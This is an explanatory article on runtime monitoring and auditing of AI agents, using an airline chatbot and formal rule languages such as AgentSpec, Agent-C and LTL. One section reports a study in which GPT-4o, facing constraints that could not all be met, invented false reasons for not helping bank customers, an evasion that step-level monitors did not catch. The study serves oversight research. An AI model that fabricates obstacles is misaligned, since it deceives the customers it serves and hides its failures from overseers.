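# Runtime monitoring of AI agents against stated constraints, and what auditing a planner from its behaviour can reveal

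## Agents, constraints, monitors and audits

Runtime monitoring means checking a computer system's actions against rules stated in advance, while the system is running. Auditing means examining a system's behaviour over many runs, usually afterwards and often from outside the organisation that operates it. Engineers monitored safety-critical machinery and business processes long before chatbots existed. Both practices are now also applied to AI agents, which are systems that choose actions in steps to carry out a task, such as a language model that books flights, pays refunds or edits files through software tools.

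### An airline agent with four rules

Suppose an airline puts a language model in charge of its customer service chat. The model can look up a reservation, cancel it, pay a refund, offer a voucher and write to the customer. The airline gives it four rules.

- R1: Cancel a reservation only after a check on that reservation has shown no flight flown.
- R2: Refunds in one day total at most $1,000.
- R3: Every complaint eventually gets an answer.
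- R4: Customers with identical claims get identical offers.

R1 is modelled on the airline agent in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test suite in which language models serve simulated customers. The agent books, modifies and cancels flights and handles refunds and compensation under a written policy. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reprints the policy of the older τ-bench, which lets the agent cancel only whole trips that the customer has not begun to fly. The policy also states that the booking interface "does not check these for the agent", so a prohibited cancellation goes through if the agent forgets to check.

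The other three rules are invented but plausible. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) gives two examples of typical business rules. One bans transactions above an account's daily limit, which resembles R2, and the other requires a company to eventually pay every valid invoice, which has the same form as R3. R4 fills a gap in the τ-bench policy, which allows but does not require the agent to offer certain customers who complain about a cancelled flight a certificate worth $100 per passenger. If two silver-tier members, each travelling in a party of three, made the same complaint on the same afternoon, the policy would let the agent give one of them $300 and the other nothing, which R4 forbids.

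The four rules differ in what observation can settle.

### From events to verdicts

An agent contains a planner, which maps a starting situation and a goal to a sequence of actions. In some systems, such as a delivery scheduler, the planner is the whole agent. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, represents a plan as π = (a₁, …, aₙ), a finite sequence of actions from the agent's set of tools, each paired with the state just before it. A delivery scheduler outputs this sequence before any truck moves. The airline's language model typically picks one action at a time, after seeing the result of the last, so any plan it has may be visible only in its actions.

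A trace is the recorded sequence of observable events in one run of an agent: its actions, their arguments, their results and any recorded states. A constraint is a rule, stated in advance, that says which traces are acceptable. In the simplest case, it can be treated as the set of acceptable traces.

Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith turn these ideas into definitions that a program can meet. At each step t the agent receives an input iₜ, perhaps a customer's message or the result of a lookup, and produces an output oₜ, perhaps a reply or a tool call. The output may depend on everything so far:

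oₜ = M(i₁, o₁, …, iₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁, iₜ)

M stands for the model, and the definition assumes nothing about how M works. An input may be empty, which covers an agent that takes several actions in a row without new input. An *assessment property* is a function f that takes any non-empty finite history of input–output pairs and returns a value. The value can be a number, such as a count of refunds, or a verdict (violated, satisfied or not yet settled). A monitor is a program that computes f.

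This definition is broad enough to cover both a ten-line script and a large language model, provided each returns the right value for the history so far. It leaves open how the program recognises that a particular message or tool call counts as "a check on reservation B". The program relies on labels for this, which are statements that some component marks true or false at each step.

Take a customer who wants to cancel two reservations, A and B.

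| Step | Input to the agent | Output of the agent | Verdict on R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer asks to cancel A and B | Look up A | Not yet settled |
| 2 | Record of A: no flight flown | Cancel A | Not yet settled |
| 3 | Confirmation that A is cancelled | Refund $400 for A | Not yet settled |
| 4 | Confirmation of the refund | Cancel B | Violated |

The agent breaches R1 at step 4 by cancelling B without first looking it up. R1 requires a check, so the cancellation is a violation even if the customer had flown no part of B.

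Now suppose that nobody was monitoring and the airline has only the stored log. Alamdari and colleagues define a *log auditor* for this case. Writing p₁ for the first input–output pair, p₂ for the second and so on, the log auditor applies f to every prefix of the log, meaning the first pair, then the first two, then the first three, and returns the whole list of results:

f′(p₁, …, pₙ) = (f(p₁), f(p₁, p₂), …, f(p₁, …, pₙ))

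For the log above, that list is the last column of the table. It shows where the run went wrong, which a single "violated" for the whole conversation would not. Anyone who has a monitor can build a log auditor by calling the monitor repeatedly on longer and longer pieces of the log. Both perform the same computation, but the monitor can raise an alarm while the customer is still in the chat, whereas the log auditor may process the conversation a month later.

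An audit in the ordinary sense covers more than this. Alamdari and colleagues describe it as a systematic and possibly independent examination of a system's past behaviour against a prescribed set of properties. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) includes a wider range of evidence. An auditor weighs test results, logs, documentation, development records and monitors' output, including their verdicts, against a stated claim within a stated scope. The auditor can also produce new evidence. Besides reading last month's chats, an auditor of the airline could pose as two customers, submit the same claim twice and compare the offers. An audit, then, is a systematic examination of a system's behaviour over many runs, including past runs and any the auditor stages.

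### Proof, enforcement and training

People who want an agent to keep its rules have other tools than monitoring, and the vocabulary tends to blur them.

One approach is verification before deployment. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, lecture notes from Université Paris-Saclay, contrasts monitoring with model checking, which starts from a mathematical model S of the system and checks whether a property φ holds on *all* executions of S. A positive result covers every possible run, but it depends on the accuracy of S. If S omits something the real system does, the proof may not hold for the real system. If S contains executions that could never occur, the check may report faults that the real system does not have. It is hard to see how to obtain a precise S for a large language model that converses with the public.

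A monitor does not need S. It checks only the actual run, up to the current point, so a year of verdicts that R1 was satisfied does not prove that tomorrow's chat will satisfy it. The methods do help each other. Bollig notes that an analysis done in advance typically establishes that a correct monitor for a given property exists. Terminology also varies. Dantas and colleagues use "verification" for any check of a plan against a property, before, during or after execution, so they count monitoring as one kind of verification.

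Enforcement, by contrast, means blocking, replacing or delaying an agent's action so that the constraint holds. *Monitoring Data Minimisation* (2018) describes the classical monitor, which receives events from a system whose internals it cannot see, outputs verdicts and never alters the execution. Such a monitor would report at step 4 that the agent had cancelled B without a check, but B would stay cancelled. Alamdari and colleagues also define *intervening monitors*, which can change the agent's inputs or replace its outputs. Products described as monitoring may only report violations, or they may intervene.

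Training changes how a model tends to behave wherever anyone uses it, whether the developer fine-tunes it or rewards it for answers that human raters prefer. Alamdari and colleagues call this model-level safety and distinguish it from product-level safety, which concerns the rules of a particular product, sector or jurisdiction. They note that training does not guarantee compliance in deployment, because attackers can still get safety-trained models to misbehave. R2 suggests a more ordinary reason for keeping the two separate. The airline sets the $1,000 figure and may change it next quarter, and it very likely rents its model from a company that doesn't know the rule. The airline is still responsible for the results. Alamdari and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which Air Canada was liable for false statements its chatbot made to a customer.

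### Three levels of access

What a monitor or auditor can establish depends on how much of the system it can observe. With black-box access, the observer sees only inputs and outputs, whether it poses queries or just watches. It cannot see the source code, the architecture or the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Gray-box access adds an approximate model of the system. White-box access exposes all of the internals.

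A toy system of Bollig's shows how even a rough model of a system can help a monitor. The system emits the signal *p* any number of times, then either *r* or *e* once, and after that only *p* for ever. The signal *e* marks an error. An observer who knows this pattern can conclude on seeing *r* that no error will ever occur, while an observer who does not know it cannot rule out that an *e* comes next. The airline's equivalent might be the knowledge that its chat software disables every tool once the agent has said goodbye. A monitor with this fact built in can determine at the goodbye that the chat will contain no unchecked cancellation, whereas a monitor without it has to leave the verdict open.

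This way of drawing the levels follows Bollig, who sorts systems by how good a model of them is available. Writers on AI audits sort them by what the developer hands over, and their "gray-box" is therefore a different thing:

- *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) applies the term to limited access to a model's inner workings, such as some neuron activations or the probabilities from which it samples its words. It adds a separate category, outside-the-box access, for information about how a company developed and deployed the system.
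- *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) has a similar scheme and counts the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out on the way to an answer, as gray-box material.
- In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) the term covers possession of the logs, prompts and tool-call traces of a deployed agent without the weights of the underlying model. The typical holder is a business that runs somebody else's model.

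The airline fits that last description. In Bollig's terms, however, its logs alone give it only black-box access, with a good record of inputs and outputs. It has gray-box access when it also has some model of how the agent and its software behave. The discussion below uses "gray-box" in Bollig's sense.

According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, third parties who examine the most advanced models often have only black-box access, granted at the developer's discretion. The black-box case therefore deserves the most attention, even though it is the hardest.

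### Actions without an undo

An AI agent can do harm without anyone acting on its output, and some of its actions cannot be undone. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists payments, deleting data and sending messages among these, and argues that the need to detect failures during the run grows with the stakes and with irreversibility. Requiring a person to approve every step becomes a weaker safeguard over time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how users of the company's coding agent stop paying close attention to what they are approving after they have approved many actions. In August 2026, the company replaced those prompts with an automatic check on several of its plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a classifier that examines each tool call and is meant to block those that are irreversible,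 destructive or directed outside the user's environment.

A real airline recently faced this problem with agents used by its customers. On November 11, 2026, United (2026) announced that it would bar unauthorised third-party AI assistants from its booking channels, because their actions may lead to unintended purchases, account changes or the spending of a customer's miles. It added that flight check-in requires a human to acknowledge that the bags hold no banned substances, which is a constraint on the order of events much like R1. United described risks but reported no incidents. Customers already use such assistants, and CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* names products from Meta and OpenAI. A company can try to bar other people's agents, but if it runs its own, it has to find out what that agent is doing.

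How much monitoring and auditing can reveal depends on the answers to two questions. The first is which violations of a stated constraint a monitor can detect from the events it can observe, and how soon. The second is what anyone can infer about a planner from its acts alone, over any number of runs.

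## Turning a written rule into one a machine can check

Before a monitor can check the rule "Cancel a reservation only after a check on that reservation has shown no flight flown", somebody has to decide which recorded events count as a cancellation and which as a check, how to tell that both concern the same reservation, and what result the check must return. Researchers have built small formal languages for writing down such decisions, and R1 takes a different form in each.

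### R1 in three languages

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, describe the simplest. A rule in their language, AgentSpec, has a trigger (the event that activates it), a check (conditions that must all hold) and an enforcement (what happens then). In their own example an agent is about to transfer money, and if the recipient is not a family member, the user has to confirm. R1 fits the same pattern:

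```
rule @check_before_cancel
trigger cancel_reservation
check !no_flown_confirmed
enforce stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not", and the name `no_flown_confirmed` stands for nearly all of R1. AgentSpec's grammar offers true, false, "not" and named conditions like this one, called predicates. A programmer has to supply a function that evaluates each predicate. For R1, the function would have to search the log for an earlier check, compare the reservation numbers and read the result. If the programmer forgets to compare the numbers, the rule looks the same but lets the agent cancel reservation B based on a check of reservation A.

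But AgentSpec covers things that the other two languages leave out. Events other than tool calls can trigger a rule, such as a pedestrian appearing ahead of a self-driving car or rain starting. The rule also specifies the response, which may be to stop, ask the user, make the model re-examine its plan or run some other action.

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, put the order of events into the rule itself. Their language, Agent-C, has a "before" clause with four parts: the call to control, a condition that selects which of those calls the rule covers, the call that must have come earlier, and a condition that links the two. R1 becomes:

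```
before(
  cancel_reservation(reservation_id = r1), True,
  f: check_no_flown(reservation_id = r2),
  r1 == r2 && output(f) == "true"
)
```

`True` in the second position means the rule applies to every cancellation. The letter `f` names the earlier call so the last line can refer to its output. Other operators require that one call follow another, that calls occur in a fixed sequence, that every call to a given tool meet a condition, or that a call occur at least once.

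Agent-C can also query the tools' stored data when the agent proposes a call. Kamath and colleagues need this for a shop's rule that refunds go back to the original payment method, which the conversation may never have mentioned. For R1, such a query might be `state(no_flight_flown(r)) == true`. This tests whether the customer has flown any part of the trip, whereas the "before" clause tests whether the agent checked. The agent that cancelled B without checking would therefore pass if the customer had flown no part of B.

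He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, formalised the policy of the τ² airline agent itself, so R1 has a published formula. With slightly simplified notation it is:

∀c : Cancel-Resv. ∃c′ : No-Flown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.rid = c.rid ∧ c′.r = true

For every call c that cancels a reservation, there must be a call c′ to the tool No-Flown such that c′ came before c, both calls carried the same reservation ID, and c′ returned true.

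The formula is more specific than the English rule about what counts as a check. In the earlier log, the agent cancelled reservation A after a lookup showed no flight flown. That seems to satisfy the English rule, but it violates the formula because the lookup calls a different tool, Get-Resv. He et al. also treat a lookup as insufficient. Their verifier rejects an example plan that looks up the reservation, confirms that the customer booked within the last 24 hours and cancels, because the flown-status check is missing. An airline could just as reasonably decide that a lookup is enough, and its monitor would then return different verdicts on the same log.

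Soteria has one more symbol of interest, ⇝, which stands for the flow of data from one call into another. He and colleagues use it for the rule that a refund must derive from a reservation:

∀c : Refund-Resv. ∃c′ : Get-Resv. c′.r ⇝ c.amount ∧ c.rid = c′.rid

Suppose a rule requires the refund amount to come from the reservation. If the customer writes "I paid $400" and the agent copies the number from the message, the refund breaks the rule even if $400 is correct. Agent-C can compare values, which would catch a wrong amount but not a right amount from the wrong place. Checking only the source would not stop an agent from looking up a $400 fare and refunding $4,000, because that amount is still derived from the reservation. When a plan is written as a program, Soteria traces the source by recording which calls contributed to each variable. This is harder when a language model picks the amount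 freely, since no variable records where the number came from.

| What the rule needs | AgentSpec | Agent-C | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of calls | Inside a hand-written predicate | "Before", "after" and sequence operators | The symbol ≺ |
| Same reservation in both calls | Inside a hand-written predicate | Comparison of arguments | Comparison of arguments |
| Facts in the company's database | Inside a hand-written predicate | A state query | Only as the result of a recorded call |
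| Origin of a value | Inside a hand-written predicate | Only by comparing values | The symbol ⇝ |
| Response to a violation | Part of the rule | Fixed by the system | Fixed by the system |

### How often translation fails

Few airline managers write first-order logic, so a language model is the obvious choice to translate their rules. Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck of the field. Their main evidence is one benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations into a planning language were semantically correct.

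The figure originally comes from *Planetarium* (2024), by Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues. They gave models a description of a puzzle, such as blocks to restack or balls for a robot to carry between rooms, and a formal definition of the possible actions. The model had to write the starting state and the goal in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which planning programs take as input. A separate program turned the model's answer and the reference answer into graphs, filled in whatever the goal implied, and tested whether the graphs matched.

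The 24.8% came from GPT-4o, working without examples. Of its answers, 96.1% were well-formed and 94.4% were solvable, so in about 70% of cases a planner would have solved the wrong problem without any sign of error. The 34.2% came from Gemma 2 27B, a model with public weights, after Zuo and colleagues had fine-tuned it for the task. The "range" therefore consists of two models' scores under different conditions, and other models in the study scored lower than both. Many of the errors were just added object types that the given definitions did not contain, which the models apparently took from other versions of the same puzzles in their training data. Accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored these additions.

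Newer models have exceeded that figure. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, tested models on samples of about 60 problems from the same benchmark. GPT-5.5 got 93.2% right, or 98.3% with one worked example in the prompt. Opus 4.7 got 96.7% right at the first attempt and all of them right after a round of automatic feedback and repair. GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model, got only 26.7% right, so a company that economises on the translator may still get about the old figure.

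There is not yet enough evidence to conclude that translation is solved. Rosa and colleagues note that much of the benchmark text is already close to the formal structure that the model has to produce, which is rarely true of a company policy. On problems with quantities and durations, the two strong models reproduced the reference answer in only 7% to 25% of cases, although the pipeline accepted nearly all of their answers. That test is strict, since an answer that differs from the reference may still be faithful to the text, but nobody can easily tell which ones are. Rosa and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini as a critic to compare translations with the original text, then checked 24 of its judgments by hand. The critic was right in 13 of them, and it accepted three of the seven translations that were unfaithful.

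All of this concerns planning problems, which describe a situation and a goal, whereas R1 restricts sequences of actions. Such restrictions are usually written in temporal logic. Dantas and colleagues report that translation into temporal logic gives well-formed output in over 90% of cases, but they found no study with a semantic error rate below 10% in open-ended domains. They also give most of their principal claims the lowest grade of certainty. Wang and colleagues offer some more direct evidence. They had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules for household robots, and the rules reached 95.56% precision and 70.96% recall. The rules were nearly always right when they fired, but they missed about 29% of the hazards. Missed hazards are the worse kind of error for a monitor, because someone will complain about a rule that fires wrongly and get it fixed, whereas a missing rule produces no event.

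### Drafting by machine, checking by hand

He and colleagues use a language model to propose formulas from the policy and the tool descriptions. Because they expect the draft to contain mistakes, they inspect the formulas and go through the policy clause by clause. They check that every rule about changes to stored data has at least one formula if it can be enforced from the record of tool calls. The work took a few hours per domain and yielded 24 formulas for the airline, 33 for a retail shop and 41 for a set of office and file-handling tasks.

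That is a small amount for an airline to spend, but the translation was imperfect. While auditing their experimental results, He and colleagues still found formulas that misstated the policy and rules that had no formula, and corrected both. Such errors affect how to interpret Soteria's perfect conformance score, because the formulas that define conformance are the same ones the system enforces.

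Experts who write formulas by hand make such mistakes too. The shop policy that Kamath and colleagues formalise allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the user's account. Their formula accepts the original method or any payment identifier containing the text "gift_card". They call this a faithful translation, but the formula doesn't require the card to exist or to belong to the customer. Perhaps the refund tool rejects a stranger's card, in which case the tool provides the protection that the formula lacks.

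*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) uses models for many more of the steps. It compiles the written instructions that programmers leave for coding agents, in files such as AGENTS.md, into checks. More than 60,000 public code repositories contain such a file. The system first has to recover the scope of each line, because "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" does not apply to the whole project. It keeps the chain of headings above each line and has a model rewrite the line as a rule that stands alone. A model then sorts the rules by the kind of check they need.

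ContextCov turns rules from the instruction file of Microsoft's VS Code editor into several kinds of checks. It enforces a ban on the command `npm run compile` with a filter that stops the command before it runs. It checks a convention about parentheses with a search pattern over the code's structure, and the permitted folder layout with a test on file paths. Another rule forbids programmers to use one component's storage keys merely as a way of changing that component. Whether a piece of code does this depends on its purpose, so ContextCov asks a language model to judge the code and only issues a warning, without blocking anything, if the model finds a violation.

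Compliance reached 88.3% on 300 software tasks, compared with 67.0% when the instructions were only in the prompt and 50.3% when a language model reviewed the work instead. Sharma excludes instructions too vague to check, arguing that nobody can enforce them reliably without learning more about what their author wanted.

### What a correct formula leaves out

Even if the translation is exactly what the airline asked for and the monitor has no bugs, the airline can be sure only that it will learn of any trace that breaks the formula. The agent could satisfy the formula and still not do what the airline wanted when it wrote the rule.

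R1 can fail in this way. At 9 a.m. the agent checks reservation A and finds that no flight has been flown. The customer stops replying, boards the plane at 10, and at 1 p.m. writes from the arrivals hall to confirm the cancellation. The agent cancels. The formula holds because the earlier check of the same reservation returned true, so the customer gets a refund for a flight already taken. Adding Agent-C's state query closes this gap if the airline's database records departures promptly. The ban on `npm run compile` has a similar weakness. It is meant to prevent a needless full recompilation, but an agent may still cause one by starting the compiler with a different command. A better formula exists in both cases, but someone has to think of the failure before they can write it.

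A harder problem is an action that no general rule forbids. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* that an edit to a program may follow every policy and every required order of tool calls and still be premature, because the agent has not established that the change is needed. For example, the agent may have read the function it is editing but none of the code that calls it.

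The ECLoop system writes new rules for each task. A language model reads the bug report and the structure of the code, then proposes what the agent should inspect before it edits or submits, such as every caller of the function in question. Ordinary software then ties each proposal to particular files and functions and discards any it cannot tie to something checkable. If the agent tries to edit too early, ECLoop holds the edit back and lists the missing evidence. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, the share solved at the first attempt rose by 4.8 to 11.8 percentage points across two models and two agent programs, while the agents used somewhat fewer tokens.

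Those gains suggest that part of "have a good reason" does translate into checkable conditions. ECLoop's conditions have the same form as R1, requiring the agent to look at something before it acts. They also share R1's limit. The log can show that the agent opened the calling code, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may still misread it. And since ECLoop drops any condition that it cannot make checkable, it is least likely to require the evidence that is hardest to check.

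Rules can also conflict. In *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) of J.P. Morgan AI Research studied "irreconcilable" constraints, which no response can satisfy all at once at some point in a conversation. GPT-4o played a bank employee who had to help customers, while a controller forbade the one step that would have helped, such as opening the customer's bill. A second model played an increasingly frustrated customer. The researchers then removed the agent's honest options level by level. They removed the billing data so that the agent could not disclose it, penalised the agent for dropping its role, told it that it did not know the bank's policies, and finally forbade it to retract earlier claims.

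At the four lowest levels, where the agent still had honest options, it invented no obstacles in 360 turns. Instead it disclosed data, admitted to being an AI or sent the customer elsewhere. In six of eight 60-turn sessions at two of the higher levels, it made up external reasons for not helping. It told one customer that a hand-off between the customer record system and the billing module was taking longer than expected, though its instructions mentioned neither a hand-off nor a billing module. It invented such reasons in 14 of 240 turns at the level that removed the data and in 71 of 240 at the level that also ruled out retractions.

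The evidence is thin, since it comes from a handful of sessions with one model that is now old. Rodríguez and colleagues describe the behaviour as spontaneous, but this overstates it, because instructions introduced at the lower levels permitted "plausible explanations" and hinted at the strategy. Still, the model invented nothing in response to those hints as long as it had an honest way out, so blocking the honest options does seem to matter.

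A controller that checks only steps lets an invented obstacle through, because the obstacle is a message rather than a forbidden step. The airline's log would show no violations even though the customer had been lied to. Software can search a set of formulas for contradictions before deployment, but "be helpful" and "stay in character" are not formulas, and in these experiments they were one side of the conflict. It is easier to make sure the rules always permit an honest refusal. Soteria's cancellation plan does this by including one end state for completed cancellations and another for requests that the policy does not allow.

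## What an unfinished run can prove

A monitor gives its verdicts while the chat is still going on, so it has only the beginning of a run to work with. That is enough to prove a breach of R1 once the agent has cancelled reservation B without checking it, because nothing later can undo the breach. But no beginning, however long, is enough for a verdict on R3, "Every complaint eventually gets an answer". This limit follows from the form of the rule, so better software would not remove it.

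The theory behind these claims mostly uses linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli brought into computer science in 1977. A formula in this logic is true or false of a whole run, and the logic treats a run as an infinite sequence of steps. At each step some labels are true and the rest are false. "Not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→) have their usual meanings, and four operators refer to what comes later:

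- □φ, "always φ": φ holds at this step and at every later one.
- ◇φ, "eventually φ": φ holds at this step or at some later one.
- ○φ, "next φ": φ holds at the next step.
- φ U ψ, "φ until ψ": ψ holds at this step or some later one, and φ holds at every step before that.

R3 becomes □(complaint → ◇answer). This version lets one answer cover every complaint still open, which is good enough here.

R1 takes more care. The logic has no variables for reservations, so each reservation needs its own copy of the formula with its own labels. For reservation B, let *check* mean that a check on B shows no flight flown, and *cancel* that the agent cancels B. The obvious formula is ¬cancel U check, but "until" requires the check to happen at some point, so a customer who never mentioned B would put the agent in breach. The formula also has to allow for the case in which the agent never cancels B:

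(¬cancel U check) ∨ □¬cancel

### Three verdicts

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, define what a monitor should report about a finite beginning u of a run:

- *satisfied*, if uσ satisfies φ for every infinite continuation σ;
- *violated*, if uσ breaks φ for every infinite continuation σ;
- *not yet settled*, in all other cases.

The paper's example has almost the same form as R1. A program must not start parallel threads before it has finished initialising, which is written as ¬spawn U init. Before either event has occurred, a monitor limited to "true" and "false" would have to give a verdict that later events could contradict. A third verdict allows it to leave the result open. The definition requires the monitor to report "satisfied" or "violated" at the first event after which every possible continuation would give that same result. Both verdicts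 are final, so monitoring of that formula can then stop.

The verdict on a compound rule can't always be computed from the verdicts on its parts. Take the rule "eventually the agent sends a message, or eventually it takes a step without sending one". At the start of the run, neither half is settled, but the whole rule is already satisfied because the first step must either send a message or not. Most pairs of unsettled halves form an unsettled whole, so no fixed way of combining two "not yet settled" verdicts is always right. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) solves the problem by combining the sets of runs and beginnings that settle each part, instead of the verdicts.

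### Rewriting the rule after each event

One way to compute the verdicts is formula progression. After each event, the monitor replaces the formula with whatever the rest of the run must satisfy. Writing φ′ for the rewritten form of φ, the rules are:

- A label becomes true if it holds at this step and false if it does not.
- ○φ becomes φ.
- □φ becomes φ′ ∧ □φ.
- ◇φ becomes φ′ ∨ ◇φ.
- φ U ψ becomes ψ′ ∨ (φ′ ∧ (φ U ψ)).
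- For "not", "and" and "or", the monitor rewrites the parts and keeps the connective.

The monitor then simplifies the result. If only "true" is left, the verdict is satisfied, and if only "false" is left, it is violated.

If the next event neither checks nor cancels B, ¬cancel U check becomes false ∨ (true ∧ (¬cancel U check)), which simplifies to the original formula. The "always" part, □¬cancel, also stays the same, so the rule is unchanged. If the event is a successful check, the "until" part becomes true, and so does the whole rule. If the agent cancels B first, the "until" part becomes false ∨ (false ∧ …) and the "always" part becomes false ∧ …, so the whole rule becomes false.

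Here is the earlier chat about reservations A and B with a greeting added, counting each tool call and its result as one event:

| Step | Event | What remains of R1 for A | What remains of R1 for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent greets the customer | Whole formula | Whole formula |
| 2 | Check on A: no flight flown | True | Whole formula |
| 3 | Agent cancels A | True | Whole formula |
| 4 | Agent refunds $400 for A | True | Whole formula |
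| 5 | Agent cancels B | True | False |

R1 as a whole requires every copy to hold, so it stays unsettled after step 2 even though the copy for A is satisfied. It becomes violated at step 5.

Bauer and colleagues instead compile the formula in advance into a small state machine that reads events and outputs verdicts. The machine for their initialisation rule has three states, one for each verdict. In the worst case, the number of states is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but the machines for the real specifications they tried were about as large as the formulas. Alamdari and colleagues prefer progression for AI agents because a person can read the remaining formula and operators can add a rule without recompiling anything. In the worst case, however, progression makes the formula grow exponentially.

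Progression gives exactly the three-valued verdicts only if the simplifier recognises every formula that is bound to be true or bound to be false. Amjad and colleagues proved this equivalence, which earlier work had stated without proof. Ordinary simplifiers miss some of these formulas. "The next step is a refund, or the next step is not a refund" is true of any run, but a simplifier that treats the two halves as unrelated will reduce it to true only after one more step. A weak simplifier can also miss a violation forever, as an example adapted from Bauer and colleagues shows. The formula □(p ∨ ◇false) means the same as □p, since "false" never comes true. When p fails, progression leaves ◇false, which it rewrites to ◇false after every later event, so the simplifier never reports the violation. Alamdari and colleagues cite the view that such formulas are rare in practice. If the labels are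 right, progression may miss a verdict but never gives a wrong one.

### Safety and liveness

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines the difference between a rule that forbids something, like R1, and a rule that demands something, like R3. Let P be the set of runs that a rule accepts.

- P is a *safety* property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P.
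- P is a *liveness* property if every finite beginning has some continuation that lies in P.

So a breach of a safety property happens at an identifiable point and can't be undone by anything later in the run, whereas an unfinished run can always still go on to satisfy a liveness property. R1 is a safety property. So is R2, the limit on daily refunds, although adding up money takes more than these four operators. R3 is a liveness property, and Alpern and Schneider give nearly the same rule as an example, which they call "guaranteed service". R4 fits neither definition because it compares different runs.

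Many rules combine safety and liveness. The over-strong version of R1, ¬cancel U check, requires that no cancellation comes before the check (safety) and that the check eventually happens (liveness). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. To see why, let S contain every run whose finite beginnings can all be continued into P. S is the smallest safety property that contains P. Let L contain the runs in P together with all runs outside S. P lies within both S and L, and any run in both must be in P, so their intersection is P. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning can be continued into it. If a beginning has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L. If it has none, all its continuations fall outside S and are therefore in L.

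S and P have exactly the same irreparable beginnings, so whenever a monitor returns "violated" for a rule, it has detected a violation of the rule's safety part.

How someone splits a rule matters, though. Alpern and Schneider also proved that any property is the intersection of two *liveness* properties, as long as the system has at least two states. R1, for instance, is equivalent to the following pair:

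- R1 holds, or from some point on the agent does nothing but send messages.
- R1 holds, or from some point on the agent does nothing but look up reservations.

If the agent cancels B unchecked, it can still satisfy either rule, but not both. Separate monitors for the two rules would never report anything, while a single monitor for their conjunction would report the violation immediately. Nobody would write R1 like this on purpose, but the example shows that a set of rules can have detectable violations even if no single rule does.

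### Why no monitor can settle R3

Pnueli and Zaks defined monitorability in 2006. A rule is monitorable after a finite beginning s if some finite continuation r would settle it, meaning that the verdict on s followed by r is "satisfied" or "violated". In the usual reading, a rule is *monitorable* without qualification if this holds for every s. R1 is monitorable as long as unchecked reservations remain, because cancelling one of them would settle it.

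R3 fails, and the argument is short:

1. Take any finite run u, whatever complaints and answers it contains.
2. Continue u with an answer at every step for ever. Each complaint in u now has a later answer, so the run keeps R3.
3. Continue u instead with a new complaint and then no answer ever. The run breaks R3.
4. Some continuations of u therefore keep the rule and others break it, so the verdict on u is "not yet settled".
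5. Since u was any finite run at all, this also holds for every extension of u. No further observation can settle the rule.

Amjad and colleagues use a rule of this form, in which every request must eventually be acknowledged, as their standard example of a rule that no runtime monitor can usefully check. This slightly understates what progression can do. After a complaint, progression turns R3 into ◇answer ∧ R3, and after the answer it turns the formula back into R3. The remaining formula therefore shows whether a complaint is open, which would probably be useful to an airline even though the monitor never reaches a verdict.

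Such rules are common. Bauer and colleagues generated monitors for 97 formulas from a public collection of specifications. For 43 of them, the monitor had a single state and could only output "not yet settled".

The airline can make violations detectable by adding a deadline, so that every complaint must be answered within 48 hours. If the log contains one step per hour, "an answer within 48 hours" is answer ∨ ○(answer ∨ ○(answer ∨ …)), with 48 nexts. Progression removes one layer each hour until only "answer" is left, and one more hour without an answer makes it false. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, observed that a response required within a fixed time behaves much like a safety property, because time keeps moving. The monitor must receive the passing of time as an event. If it ran only when the agent acted, it would miss an agent that ignored the complaint and did nothing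 else.

The new rule is stricter than R3. An answer after 49 hours satisfies "eventually" but misses the deadline. An agent that took one day to answer the first complaint, two days for the second and so on would always satisfy R3 but would at some point break any fixed deadline. Someone also has to choose the number of hours, which the original rule did not contain. In return, the monitor can determine within 48 hours of each complaint whether the agent met the deadline. The rule about *all* complaints can still only be violated or open, because there may always be another complaint.

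### Competing definitions of "monitorable"

Researchers disagree about which rules count as monitorable. Some earlier writers include only safety properties, or a subset of them. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) describes a trade-off in which requiring weaker guarantees from the monitor lets more rules qualify. Aceto and colleagues note that Pnueli and Zaks defined monitorability only relative to a given beginning of a run, so later writers had to choose whether a rule must be monitorable after every beginning or after at least one. Most chose "every", although Aceto and colleagues think "at least one" is closer to the original intention. They also found errors in frequently cited work. For example, one definition was meant to cover exactly the safety properties and their negations, but it also admits "success occurs infinitely often", which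 is neither.

Amjad and colleagues arranged the main definitions into a hierarchy and checked the proofs with Isabelle, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument. The table gives the main levels, with examples from the airline.

| Class | What a monitor can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
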